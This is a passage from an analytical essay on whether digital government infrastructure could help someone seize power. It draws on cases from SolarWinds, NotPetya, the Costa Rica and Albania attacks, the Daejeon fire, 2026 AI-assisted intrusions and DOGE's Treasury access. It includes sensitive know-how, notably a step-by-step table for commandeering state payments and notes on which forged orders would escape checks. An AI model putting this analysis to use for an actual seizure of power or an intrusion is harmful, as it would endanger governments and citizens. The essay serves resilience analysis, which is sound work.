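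Digital Dubai, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement and the federal telecommunications and digital government regulator developed UAE Pass together. The interior ministry and the federal identity authority also support it. UAE Pass had more than 12 million registered users in July 2026, according to a state news agency report in Aletihad, *World Economic Forum recognises UAE PASS as global digital government model* (2026). The year before, Biometric Update's *UAE Pass streamlines access to over 5k digital services as transactions surge* reported 322 service providers and more than 5,000 services. Estonia's card gave access to nearly 5,000 services in 2018, although governments count services differently.

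To register for UAE Pass, a new user scans an identity document and the app checks their face. Banks, money exchanges and telecom companies also use the app, according to u.ae's *The UAE Pass app*. The government's website rules, in the UAE Design System's *Login*, require every ministry to offer UAE Pass first and to request approval for any other login. Some ministries offer no other login. In October 2024 the labour ministry announced that it would delete all usernames and passwords and accept only UAE Pass, according to Nukta's *UAE Pass will soon be required to use MoHRE services* (2024). Workers use the ministry's platforms to see their contracts and file complaints against employers, so a worker without UAE Pass can no longer do either online.

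Estonia has more forms of digital ID, with the card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID, and it is preparing for a European identity wallet. The test version that Cybernetica delivered in June 2024 can issue credentials independently of the physical card, according to *Embedding a Harmonised EU Identity System into a Mature National E-State* (2026). Separate products help when one breaks, but they help less against a government that can order every issuer to cancel the same person's credentials. That person would then have to go to an office, but RIA wrote after the crisis that face-to-face checks and handwritten signatures were no longer an acceptable alternative for most services that use the card.

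### Whether a forged signature could carry an order of state

European law gives the kind of digital signature made with Estonian ID cards the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A forged order bearing a minister's digital signature would therefore reach an agency in the proper form and appear to come from the proper source, the two things Luttwak thinks officials look for. Whether officials would carry it out depends on the kind of order.

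Major decisions usually need several signatures. Under Estonia's constitution, a government regulation is valid only if the prime minister, the responsible minister and the state secretary, who heads the government's office, have all signed it. This protects well against the theft of one key. It protected less well against the 2017 flaw, when breaking three vulnerable keys would have cost $60,000 to $120,000, and it gives almost no protection against someone who controls the certification authority and can produce all three signatures alone.

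Publication is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on keys. The constitution makes only published laws binding, and a forger who published a decree would alert the people who had supposedly signed it. The prime minister could deny it on television within the hour. A forged decree might still cause confusion, and Singh's work suggests that a few hours of confusion can matter in a coup. But the forger would need soldiers and officials to believe the decree over the denial.

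Routine instructions are easier to forge successfully. Governments don't publish orders to release a payment, change the owner of a company or give a contractor access to a database. One signature may be enough, and the official who receives the order has little reason to call the sender to check.

The courts can declare a forged order void, but they need time and a working way to issue rulings. Justice officials were among the 35,000 people whose cards the government renewed first in 2017, which suggests how much their work depended on the cards. A usurper who controlled the authority could suspend the judges' certificates before they ruled. The judges could still sign on paper, but other agencies would then have to decide whether to act on the paper rulings.

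A sitting leader has little use for forgery. His own signature is genuine, and so are those of the ministers he appoints.

Elections differ because the signatures belong to the voters. In Estonian internet voting, a program encrypts the voter's choice, and the voter signs the encrypted vote with an ID card or a phone. In the most recent election, the October 2025 local elections, people cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes (45.6%) online, according to Valimised.ee, the official election site. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, gives a nearly identical share and puts the 2021 share at 46.9%. *Local Elections in Estonia* (2025), a report by Council of Europe observers, called the elections, including the internet voting, well organised and transparent.

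Voters can use a separate app to check that the system received their vote correctly. Nearly 10% of online voters did so in the 2024 European election, according to RIA's *I-voting* (2025). That is enough to catch most large-scale tampering with votes on their way to the server. If each altered vote has a one-in-ten chance of being checked, the chance that 50 altered votes all go unchecked is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent. The app does not help people who didn't vote and don't know that somebody else voted in their name. A forger who controlled the certification authority could target these people.

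Cancelling opponents' digital identities to keep them from voting would be harder. Estonia had 356 polling places in 2025, and more than half of the voters used paper ballots. According to *Election Week*, a voter guide from the party Keskerakond, people could also replace an online vote with a paper ballot until the polls closed at 8 pm on election day. Someone whose digital identity stopped working that week could still vote at a polling place.

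## Software suppliers shared by many agencies

Governments buy most of their software for email, accounts and files from private companies, and even a government that keeps its land register on paper does so. A polling place can work without digital identities, but the people who organize elections still use this software. One company may supply dozens of otherwise unconnected agencies, and it regularly sends all of them new code.

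### How an update reaches agencies that share no network

When a company updates its program, it puts the new version on its own server. Each agency's copy of the program downloads the new version, checks the company's digital signature, and installs it, often automatically. The signature proves that the update came from the company, but not that the company knew what was in it. If an intruder inside the company adds code before the company signs the update, every customer's computer will accept that code as genuine.

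The code then has whatever access the agency gave the original program. A program that draws charts may have very little, while one that monitors the agency's whole network may be able to see and change almost everything on it.

Shared suppliers therefore weaken the protection of a federated system. If the keepers of all four registers in the pension example use the same supplier's program, an intruder at the supplier has a way into each register, but would still have to find and copy the data in four different places.

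### SolarWinds: access used for spying

Many US federal agencies used Orion, a program that the software company SolarWinds sells for monitoring networks and managing the devices on them. Intruders entered the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The compromise did not become public until December 2020.

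About 18,000 public and private customers received the altered software, but the intruders broke into far fewer of them. The investigating agencies said in a joint statement, published by CISA (2021), the US cybersecurity agency, that fewer than ten federal agencies had been broken into. In March a senior official put the number at nine in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021). In April the White House named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service as the culprit.

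The Department of Justice reported that the intruders got into email accounts at 27 US attorneys' offices, which prosecute federal crimes. In the four New York offices, they reached the accounts of at least 80% of employees. The department assumed that they had every message and attachment in the compromised accounts from about 7 May to 27 December 2020. On that assumption, they still had access after the compromise became public.

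The government had to stop using the software before it could remove the intruders. CISA's *Emergency Directive 21-01* required agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off. Agencies with the expertise had to copy the affected machines as evidence first. They could not reconnect the machines until CISA told them to rebuild the operating system and reinstall Orion. In early 2021 the nine agencies began a four-week clean-up with a set list of tasks, followed by an independent review of each agency's work. Most had finished the review by 12 March. CISA and some of the agencies were still working on their response when GAO reported in January 2022.

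GAO also found that some agencies had preserved much less data than others, which limited the evidence. An agency with poor records could have missed an intruder, so the count of nine may be too low.

The investigators described the operation as intelligence gathering. The Russians read prosecutors' mail, but the prosecutors still worked for the attorney general. None of the official accounts mentions an agency that made a payment, issued a decision or changed a policy on the intruders' orders.

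Stolen email could still help plotters plan a seizure of power. They might learn from it which prosecutors were investigating them, or find material to blackmail an official. But they would then have to persuade or frighten that official, as plotters did before computers.

### NotPetya: access used for destruction

In June 2017 attackers used the same kind of access to destroy data. They went through the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program used by about 80% of the country's companies, according to *Ukraine finally battens down its leaky cyber hatches after attacks* (Williams, 2017).

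An altered update sent out on 22 June contained malicious code, known as NotPetya, that lay dormant for five days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). On 27 June the code began spreading between computers and irreversibly encrypting their contents, while displaying a fake ransom note. It reached at least 65 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Three-quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk, whose Ukrainian office had installed the update, lost its computer systems worldwide within about an hour and had to replace 49,000 computers.

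Accounts of the damage to Ukraine's government conflict. Deputy Prime Minister Pavlo Rozenko wrote that every monitor in the cabinet was locked and the government secretariat's entire network was down, according to RFE/RL (2017). A government statement that day, quoted in Hromadske's *Unknown Virus Attacks Dozens Of Ukrainian Companies*, said only that the virus had attacked some personal computers and that the cabinet's servers were unaffected. Interfax-Ukraine's *Huge cyber-attack at Ukrainian govt agencies' network stopped* (2017) reported the cabinet's announcement the next day that the attack had stopped and specialists were restoring lost data. A week later, Ukraine was moving to extend its tax deadline by a month to help affected businesses, according to Reuters' *Police Seize Servers of Ukrainian Software Firm Suspected of Malware Attack* (2017).

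The president's office and the finance ministry escaped the attack. Dmytro Shymkiv, the office's deputy head, told Williams this was because his team had spent three years replacing bad habits with good ones. He was crediting his own team, but the finance ministry had also overhauled its security after an earlier attack. State-owned companies did much worse. An official at the National Security and Defence Council said that all of them, including the state banks, had been attacked, and that the government had no power to set or check their security rules.

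Ukraine ranked 60th out of 63 economies for digital competitiveness that year, so a country can lose data through a shared supplier even if its government isn't highly digitized.

The White House blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. According to the indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*, a Pennsylvania health system lost critical medical computers for about a week. Damage this hard to control may suit a foreign state that wants to weaken its neighbour, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to govern, because destroying Ukrainian companies' tax accounts doesn't make those companies pay him taxes.

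According to the White House, the SolarWinds intruders' access let them spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems. An agency that finds an altered update on its machines therefore can't assume that the intruder only wants to read its files.

### Flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

Intruders can also use security flaws that suppliers created by mistake. Researchers list these flaws in a public catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). Another tracker's count for 2026 was slightly lower, and its count for all of 2025 was 48,150. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the new entries to people using AI to search for flaws.

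Attackers exploit very few of the software flaws that are published. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. That is equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI, having used 14 of 1,061. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, concluded that AI-assisted discovery was "overhyped relative to the evidence available today", according to The Next Web.

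The falling percentage is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws is still rising. VulnCheck's count grew by 10% from one half-year to the next, while the number of published flaws grew by 45%. Google's narrower count also rose, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Google's researchers found that attackers were getting better at using AI to study published fixes and then attack customers who hadn't installed them (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

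VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) examined 1,611 AI-found flaws with a 90-day disclosure deadline and described a growing gap between finding such flaws and patching them. Anthropic, a US AI company, runs Project Glasswing, which uses AI to look for software flaws. According to the same report, the project had reported more than 23,000 findings by mid-year, of which only 126 had become catalogue entries. By 9 November, VulnCheck attributed 442 entries to Anthropic, as Cornelißen notes, which is still less than 2% of the number of findings reported by mid-year.

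When defenders find a flaw, an agency becomes safer only after the people who maintain the software fix it and the agency installs the fix. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look for the flaw. In 2021 a White House official said agencies had "hours, not days" to install one important set of fixes, and AI has probably shortened the time they have to install others.

This favours attackers in a government with many old systems. Some of its software no longer has a maintainer, and staff may have to test each fix in case it breaks something else. Consultants found that the Ukrainian finance ministry's budget system ran on a platform from 2000, with database software that the ministry should have upgraded in 2006. Unlicensed software made this worse, because its users couldn't install security fixes. According to a 2016 industry survey, 82% of software in Ukraine was unlicensed.

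Suppose 2,000 of the year's flaws are in products that such a government uses. At the usual rate, attackers would exploit about 28 of them, but the staff can't know in advance which 28, so they have to consider all 2,000. A government with a few modern systems might have 200 flaws to consider, and attackers would exploit about three. If its suppliers fix flaws quickly and its computers install the fixes automatically, using AI to find flaws probably helps that government more than it helps attackers.

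Automatic installation also spreads altered updates. Waiting a week before installing updates could have spared many M.E.Doc customers, because the damage began five days after the altered update was released. The same delay would not have helped Orion customers, because the intruders stayed hidden for months. A week is also far too long to delay installing a fix that attackers are already studying.

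AI might also let an intruder at a supplier explore more of its customers' networks. The SolarWinds intruders had a way into thousands of organizations but used it in relatively few, perhaps to stay hidden or perhaps because they didn't have enough people to explore more networks. AI agents could do much of that exploring, so a lack of people might not limit a future intruder.

### Buying from more than one supplier

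Agencies can avoid a single point of failure by using several suppliers, but this makes it more likely that at least one supplier will send out an altered update. Suppose ten agencies need the same kind of program, and each supplier has a 2% chance per year of sending out an altered update. The agencies can all buy from one supplier, or five can buy from each of two.

| In a given year | One supplier | Two suppliers |
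|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agency receives an altered update | 2% | about 4% |
| Chance that all ten agencies receive one | 2% | 0.04% |
| Average number of agencies affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second supplier makes it much less likely that all ten agencies are affected at once, as someone trying to paralyse or monitor the whole government would want. But it gives a spy who needs access to just one agency, no matter which, two suppliers to try instead of one. The pension claim also becomes more likely to fail if the four registers it needs are divided between the suppliers, because a failure at either supplier could stop it.

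The 0.04% figure holds only if the suppliers fail independently, and Estonia's separate signature products did not fail independently in January 2026. NotPetya attacked Windows computers, so a company that used a different accounting program on Windows could still lose its data once NotPetya was inside its network.

Using a second supplier also adds cost and work. The government has to pay for another contract, train staff on both products and patch two sets of flaws. If it already struggles to install one supplier's fixes, the second product may leave it less secure.

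After the SolarWinds hack, the US government preferred improving the quality of its software suppliers to increasing their number. When a reporter asked whether agencies might leave commercial platforms for a system built from scratch, a White House official replied that stronger commercial technology, including cloud services, was already available. The official also wanted software to have security grades, similar to New York's hygiene grades for restaurants, so that buyers could reward careful companies. This could make an altered update less likely, but if every agency then buys from the company with the best grade, one failure would affect more of them. Governments face the same choice between better suppliers and more suppliers when they buy AI models.

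Paying for a second supplier is probably most worthwhile for backups and logs. If an agency keeps its backups on a separate network and runs them on different software from its main system, an intruder at one supplier can't easily destroy both the data and the copy. This costs less than running every service twice, and staff don't need to use the second product every day.

None of this does much to stop a sitting leader, who can pressure companies in his own country or give contracts to owners who owe him favours. Foreign suppliers are harder for him to control, although their own governments may be able to pressure them. Buying locally doesn't guarantee protection from foreign interference either, since the compromised M.E.Doc software was Ukrainian.

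## Attacks and failures that stopped government work

Governments can also lose their systems to a direct attack that involves no supplier, or to an accident in their own building. Four cases between 2007 and 2025 suggest how long government work stops after such a loss, and whether stopping it gives anyone political power.

### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. One person died in the riots that followed. Attackers then targeted the websites of government bodies, politicians, banks and news media for three weeks, according to Carmichael. They made large numbers of computers send requests to the sites at once, so ordinary visitors couldn't get through. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. Russia refused to help investigate the attacks.

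During the three weeks of attacks, sites went down and came back, and online banking at the largest banks failed for an hour or two at a time. The main remedy was to block traffic from abroad. This let people in Estonia use the sites again, but Estonians who were travelling could not, and foreigners could not read the Estonian news.

A flood of traffic blocks access to a website without letting the attackers in, so they could not read files or change registers. If they wanted the memorial returned to the city centre, they failed, since it still stands in a military cemetery.

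The same attack might be more useful to someone with troops on the streets, who needs officers to believe he is winning. Keeping the prime minister's denial off news sites for an evening would help him somewhat, although television and radio could still carry it.

### Costa Rica, 2022

In mid-April 2022, Conti, a criminal gang with links to Russia, encrypted files at Costa Rica's finance ministry and demanded $10 million. The digital tax service and the customs system stopped working. Over the next two weeks, the gang attacked other public bodies almost daily. *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited centre CCDCOE, reports 27 targeted institutions. The president later said that nine of them were "very affected".

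Customs had no paper procedure ready. Officials took ten days to introduce a manual import form, which then needed many more days to process, according to a security company manager in Q Costa Rica's *Conti's Attack Against Costa Rica Sparks a New Ransomware Era*, a reprint of a WIRED article. Estimates of trade losses range from $38 million a day to the chamber of foreign trade's figure of $125 million over the first two days. About 3,160 teachers went without their pay until the government agreed in May to give them an advance.

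On 31 May a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public health service. The fund shut down its critical systems, including the national health record, and went back to printing discontinued paper forms. By 6 June it had rescheduled 34,677 medical appointments, about 7% of the total. Hospitals coped much better than customs did, probably because some staff still remembered the old forms.

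The government refused to pay either gang. It got technical help from Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain. The disruption ended in late June, about ten weeks after the first attack, according to CCDCOE.

The blog post *Conti abandons all pretense at professionalism* (Dissent, 2022) reproduces messages in which Conti also talked about overthrowing the government. In one, the gang called on residents to hold rallies so that their government would pay, and suggested that if the government could not stabilize the situation, "maybe it's worth changing it?" In another, it raised the ransom to $20 million and declared, "we are determined to overthrow the government by means of a cyber attack".

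RDI reports that Carlos Alvarado, the outgoing president, thought the attack was meant to threaten the country's stability during a handover of power, not to make money. AdvIntel, a security company watching the gang from inside, thought Conti was already winding itself down and wanted a spectacular attack as cover. The messages fit AdvIntel's explanation, or simple greed, better than Alvarado's. Their author kept bringing up the price, and he threatened Peru in a similar tone at about the same time.

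Rodrigo Chaves took office as Costa Rica's new president on 8 May, as scheduled, after winning an election held before the gang encrypted anything. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, so a usurper would not have had to win over any generals, but the gang had nobody who could enter the presidential offices and give a minister an order.

Chaves gained some power from the attack. He declared a national emergency as soon as he took office, and later said the country was at war. An emergency decree in Costa Rica lets the government move money and sign contracts faster. These powers are modest, and the government did have systems to repair. But a leader elsewhere could use an attack he had nothing to do with to justify taking much broader powers.

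### Albania, 2022

On 1 May 2022 Albania closed its counters for most public services, and people had to apply through a website called e-Albania. On 15 July intruders attacked the government's systems, and the agency that ran the website took it offline to contain the damage. Many services then had neither a website nor a counter. Online tax filing continued because it ran on servers the intruders had not attacked.

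The government restored the website over the following days. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, said that all systems were working again and that the attackers had not permanently erased any data. The attackers kept publishing stolen files, including police data, so the longer-lasting harm was probably to privacy.

Albania, the United States and Microsoft blamed the Iranian state, which denied responsibility. US investigators concluded that the intruders had first got in about 14 months before the attack, so they already had access to the digital system when Albania closed the counters that provided a paper alternative. Nobody in the government seems to have known this at the time.

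Unlike Conti, these attackers had a clear political aim. Albania hosts several thousand members of the People's Mujahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, and the attackers complained in their messages that Albanians were paying for terrorists. The People's Mujahedin postponed a conference that month, citing terrorist threats, so Iran may have got a little of what it wanted, but the group stayed in Albania. In September Albania broke off diplomatic relations with Iran and gave Iranian diplomats 24 hours to leave. A few days later, a second attack made the police shut down the computers they used to check travellers at the borders.

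### South Korea, 2025

The longest disruption of the four was an accident. On 26 September 2025, lithium-ion batteries caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon while workers were replacing them. The fire destroyed 96 systems, and the other 551 at the site stopped too. Government websites and the systems of local community centres went down across the country. A week later, the government had restored 110 of the 647 systems, or 17%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The newspaper added that some of the systems still down had no substitute. Health workers had to report infectious diseases by hand. At a government building in Seoul, a notice told staff that the passes on their phones no longer opened the entrance.

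South Korea had spare copies of much of its data but very few spare systems. A standby server can take over quickly, but a copy of the data is useful only once somebody has found a machine to run it on. Only 28 systems, or 4.3%, had a standby server, according to figures that a member of parliament obtained and The Asia Business Daily published in *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). None of the 96 destroyed systems had one. The data centre said that it was backing up data at a remote site, but this covered only 352 systems.

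Civil servants kept their working files on an internal service called G-Drive, which had no outside backup because it was too large and slow to copy elsewhere. The fire permanently destroyed 858 terabytes of these files. Reports differ on whether 125,000 or 191,000 people lost files. The ministry that manages government personnel had kept all its work there. Finished reports should survive because officials also file them in a separate approval system. The fire destroyed drafts and notes, which are often the best evidence of who asked for a decision and why.

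The state auditor published its findings in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the contractor had passed the battery work to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms. Those firms did not switch off the power to the batteries. Data centre staff knew that outside workers were coming but did not check their licences. Five months earlier, an official had refused the fire service's request to inspect the building because the server rooms were a security zone.

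Full recovery took 95 days. The auditor estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million) including social costs, nearly six times the data centre's own estimate.

The Daejeon fire weakens the argument that plotters who storm a building in a digital state capture very little, even though no attacker was involved. Of the systems in Daejeon, 295 had no remote backup and 619 had no standby server. Soldiers who occupied the data centre could have threatened to switch off most of what it ran, and the government could not have moved the work to another site that week. That threat would have given them bargaining power, though they would still have needed officials to obey them.

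### How digital each country was

South Korea placed third in the UN's 2022 ranking of digital government, while Costa Rica and Albania were outside the top 50. Estonia was already well known for digital government in 2007, although it had far fewer online services than it does now.

| Case | Digitization at the time | Cause | How long services were down | Outcome for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
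| Estonia, 2007 | High for its day | Floods of traffic | Hours at a time, over three weeks | The memorial stayed in the cemetery |
| Costa Rica, 2022 | Moderate | Two criminal gangs | About ten weeks | No ransom |
| Albania, 2022 | Moderate, but with most counters closed | Attack attributed to Iran | Days | The exiles stayed, and Albania expelled Iran's diplomats |
| South Korea, 2025 | Among the highest | Battery fire | 95 days | No attacker |

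The ranking is a poor guide to how badly each country suffered. The Korean auditor's figure comes to about $5 a person for 95 days, while the Costa Rican chamber's estimate comes to about $24 a person for two days. The two figures measure different things, and the chamber, a business lobby, may have had reasons to choose a high one. Even so, a country that isn't a digital leader can lose a lot of money when its computers stop if it has moved just one important function, such as customs, onto a system it can't replace.

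How each government had prepared explains more. In all three countries, dependence on digital systems had grown faster than the ability to work without them. Costa Rica depended on its customs system but had spent little on protecting it. Mario Robles, whose security company worked on the response, told WIRED that some public bodies had nobody working on cybersecurity. South Korea had skilled staff and ample money, yet it put hundreds of systems in one place with hardly any standby servers. Albania had closed its in-person service counters before it had a reliable replacement.

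A highly digitized state is more exposed in that a single failure can disrupt more of its work. The fire in Daejeon, Korea, would have done much less damage in a country that still kept its records in local offices. But a highly digitized state can usually afford backups. The Daejeon fire caused total loss only in systems that nobody had copied, while a fire in a paper archive with no duplicates would have destroyed everything in it.

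Four cases are too few to show how these effects balance out, especially since they became famous because they went badly. Few people hear about it when a digital state switches to a spare system and carries on. An outage as short as Estonia's in December 2025, which lasted 17 minutes, would not be counted as a national crisis.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Conti's members probed the finance ministry's systems for about a week before encrypting its files. In November 2026 the FBI warned that some AI-assisted intruders were gaining privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Canadian officials reported the same.

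That month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers take software that security companies wrote to test defences and connect it to a cheap open AI model or to illegally resold access to a commercial one. AI agents then carry out most of the attack. According to Martin's summary in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agents work faster and search more thoroughly than people, learn from failed attempts and cost little to run.

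The NCSC also wrote that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. CISA reached much the same conclusion in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), after responding to "numerous" such incidents at US federal, state and local bodies. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, according to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026).

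On 5 December the FBI published a warning titled *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super intelligence" here just means AI. Skinner explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that a US executive order tells agencies to use the term. The FBI wrote that campaigns since at least October had targeted organizations around the world, including government and law enforcement, but named no victims. Because the attacks move fast, it advised organizations to let their systems cut off a compromised account automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards.

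Speed and low cost can make a large difference even if attackers learn no new techniques. Suppose 3% of a country's public bodies have left a well-known weakness open. A gang with time to try ten of them has about a one-in-four chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). If AI agents let the same gang try 200, it would almost certainly get into at least one, and on average into six. Basic security would prevent each of these break-ins, but every public body would have to maintain it, including small ones with no security staff.

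Larger institutions have been failing too. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists recent breaches at the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, as well as the CIA and the FBI. Officials have not tied all of these to AI. Companies that help victims recover told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. During a worldwide wave of attacks, a small country may have to wait for help recovering. Costa Rica got such help from Microsoft and three foreign governments in 2022, when few other countries were in trouble.

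The NCSC's reassurance may also become outdated. Current tools are noisy on a network and easy for defenders to spot, but the agency expects that future ones might be built for stealth. Intruders who avoid detection could already be missing from its count. David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet mature. A week after the post, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

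So far, the known effects on governments resemble those of older attacks. On 22 October 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, detected an AI-assisted attack that disrupted its staff systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission took several services offline itself as a precaution. It knew of no ransom demand and found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff broadly. The attack did not change who led the Commission. The NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

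An earlier campaign in Mexico reached systems that would be more useful than a payroll to someone trying to seize power. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a small group used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to break into nine government agencies, according to Gambit Security research reported in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government… records*. The victims included the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and Mexico City's civil registry, ThePrint reports. Gambit's researchers did not think the group worked for a foreign government.

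The group took 195 million identities with tax records, and 15.5 million vehicle records with names and addresses. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the first figure must include duplicates, companies or dead people. Someone trying to seize power could use these records to find opponents' homes, but could not use them to make the electoral institute declare him the winner.

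## From breaking into a system to commanding the state

The group in Mexico copied records and, as far as anyone knows, went no further. To govern through the systems it had entered, it would have needed to change what they did, get officials and banks to accept the changes, and stay in charge after somebody noticed. The table lists the steps a plotter would take to control a government's payments.

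| Step | What the plotter might do | What normally blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Find out whom each ministry pays | Limits on who can see what, and alarms on large downloads |
| Stop a service | Hold every payment to one city | Spare systems, payment by hand, and complaints from the city |
| Alter records | Replace a contractor's bank details with his own | View-only accounts, approval by a second person, and comparison with a backup |
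| Issue an instruction the system accepts | Approve a payment to a militia | Only a few officials at the paying ministry can approve payments |
| Have people and banks act on it | Get a bank to credit the militia, and the militia to turn up | Banks' fraud checks, and officials who ring the ministry to ask |
| Hold on once discovered | Keep control after the finance minister denounces him | Cancelled logins, restored backups, courts and police |

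A skilled intruder might manage the first four steps alone, but he needs other people for the last two. By then the intrusion is usually no longer secret, because a contractor whose money goes missing will complain. The ministry can cancel the stolen login and pay the contractor again. Technical skill won't help the intruder much at that stage unless the ministry's staff and the police obey him.

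The steps can also happen in a different order. Officials already follow a president's instructions, so he can ask them for access to the systems. The best-documented recent dispute over such access took place at the US Treasury in early 2025.

### How the US Treasury pays a bill

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes 87.8% of the US government's payments. These payments total $5.46 trillion a year, or about $15 billion a day, and include tax refunds, benefits, salaries and grants to the states. The steps below combine GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) with a ruling by federal judge Jeannette Vargas, *Opinion and Order* (2025).

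1. An agency decides whom to pay and sends the bureau a file of payments. The file arrives in a holding area called the "landing zone".
2. The Payment Automation Manager, the bureau's main payment program, checks the file. The bureau compares the payments with a system called Do Not Pay, which helps it spot fraud and error, and tells the agency about anything suspicious.
3. The agency certifies the file through another program, the Secure Payment System. This is its formal instruction to pay.
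4. The Payment Automation Manager sorts the certified payments into groups, and the bureau sends them to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve makes the payments, mostly as electronic transfers.
5. An accounting system records what the government has spent.

Stopping a payment is much easier than making one. Anyone who can hold a file in the landing zone can stop every payment in it without forging anything. To pay a militia, they would need an agency to certify the payment, or they would have to change a file in the Secure Payment System and hope the agency never compared it with its own records.

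### What DOGE could see and change

On the day he took office in January 2025, President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, to modernize the government's technology. He told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and systems. The billionaire Elon Musk was its public face.

The Treasury's DOGE team at first consisted of Tom Krause, who remained chief executive of a large software company, and Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for several of Musk's companies. Elez joined on 21 January and resigned on 6 February.

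The Treasury Secretary approved a plan that gave the team access to the code, applications and databases of the bureau's payment systems. According to Vargas, bureau staff saw the danger immediately and wrote precautions into the plan. Elez had to work on a bureau laptop that logged his activity, and he could edit only a separate copy of the payment programs' code. Krause got no account and could only watch while staff opened systems for him.

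GAO doesn't name Elez, but its "employee B" was appointed and resigned on the same dates. GAO found that he could view, copy and print data in the two payment programs and the accounting system. On 31 January an administrator also mistakenly gave his account the right to create, change and delete data in the Secure Payment System. Somebody had amended the access request several times, switching between "read-only" and "read/write", and left it at "read/write".

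The bureau corrected the mistake the next day. Officials told GAO that Elez could not have used the extra right, because he did not receive his login details for that system until 5 February. GAO found no sign that he had changed any data. Vargas's ruling suggests that the bureau noticed the mistake only after he had resigned, but she wrote it while the bureau was still reviewing its logs.

No known harm came of this. Because of a muddled form, an account could for about a day change payment amounts in the program that most federal agencies use to certify their payments. The cause is worrying because a plotter inside the Treasury could muddle a form on purpose.

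GAO also assessed 14 security controls and found only five fully in place. The Treasury had classed Elez's job as one whose holder could do "inestimable damage" to national security. But he had only an interim clearance, had not completed his security training and never signed the bureau's security rules. Officials had assumed he had signed them because he had a laptop, which employees are supposed to receive only after signing.

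On 30 January Elez emailed two DOGE members at another agency a file with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts that the foreign-aid agency USAID had paid them. The file was password-protected, but the email included the password. The bureau's software did not block the email, and staff found it only when they examined his laptop after he had left. The bureau considered the disclosure low-risk because the file held no addresses or Social Security numbers.

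Krause's access is harder to reconstruct because he viewed systems over colleagues' shoulders, which leaves no log entry in his name. The bureau therefore could not give GAO a full list of the systems he had seen. GAO calls its findings on access preliminary and planned a second report covering the period after 11 April 2025.

No one has confirmed that AI played a part in the case. The states that sued over the access alleged, based on press reports, that DOGE might be feeding Treasury data into an AI system on outside servers. The government submitted evidence against this, and Vargas did not rely on the allegation.

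### Holding payments and replacing an official

The team also had to help apply the president's order pausing foreign aid. It first planned to intercept USAID files, but on 27 January the State Department decided to review those itself before they reached the bureau. On 31 January the bureau and the team set up a process to identify files from four other accounts in the landing zone and copy them to the State Department. Career staff searched for the files by hand until Elez helped automate the review.

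The State Department cleared the first four files on 7 February, and the bureau paid them the same day. On 10 February, the State Department asked the bureau not to process a fifth. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 4 February, the Treasury Department (2025) had written that its review was not causing any agency's payment instructions to be suspended or rejected. That may well have been accurate when the department sent the letter, but it was no longer accurate by 10 February.

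Press reports describe earlier and broader attempts. Before any political appointee had access to the payment systems, Trump appointees and allies of Musk asked career officials to use them to freeze payments, according to a New York Times report cited in CBPP's *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*. A letter from the New Hampshire congressional delegation cites a CNN report that Krause tried to use the Treasury to shut off payments to USAID and was rebuffed.

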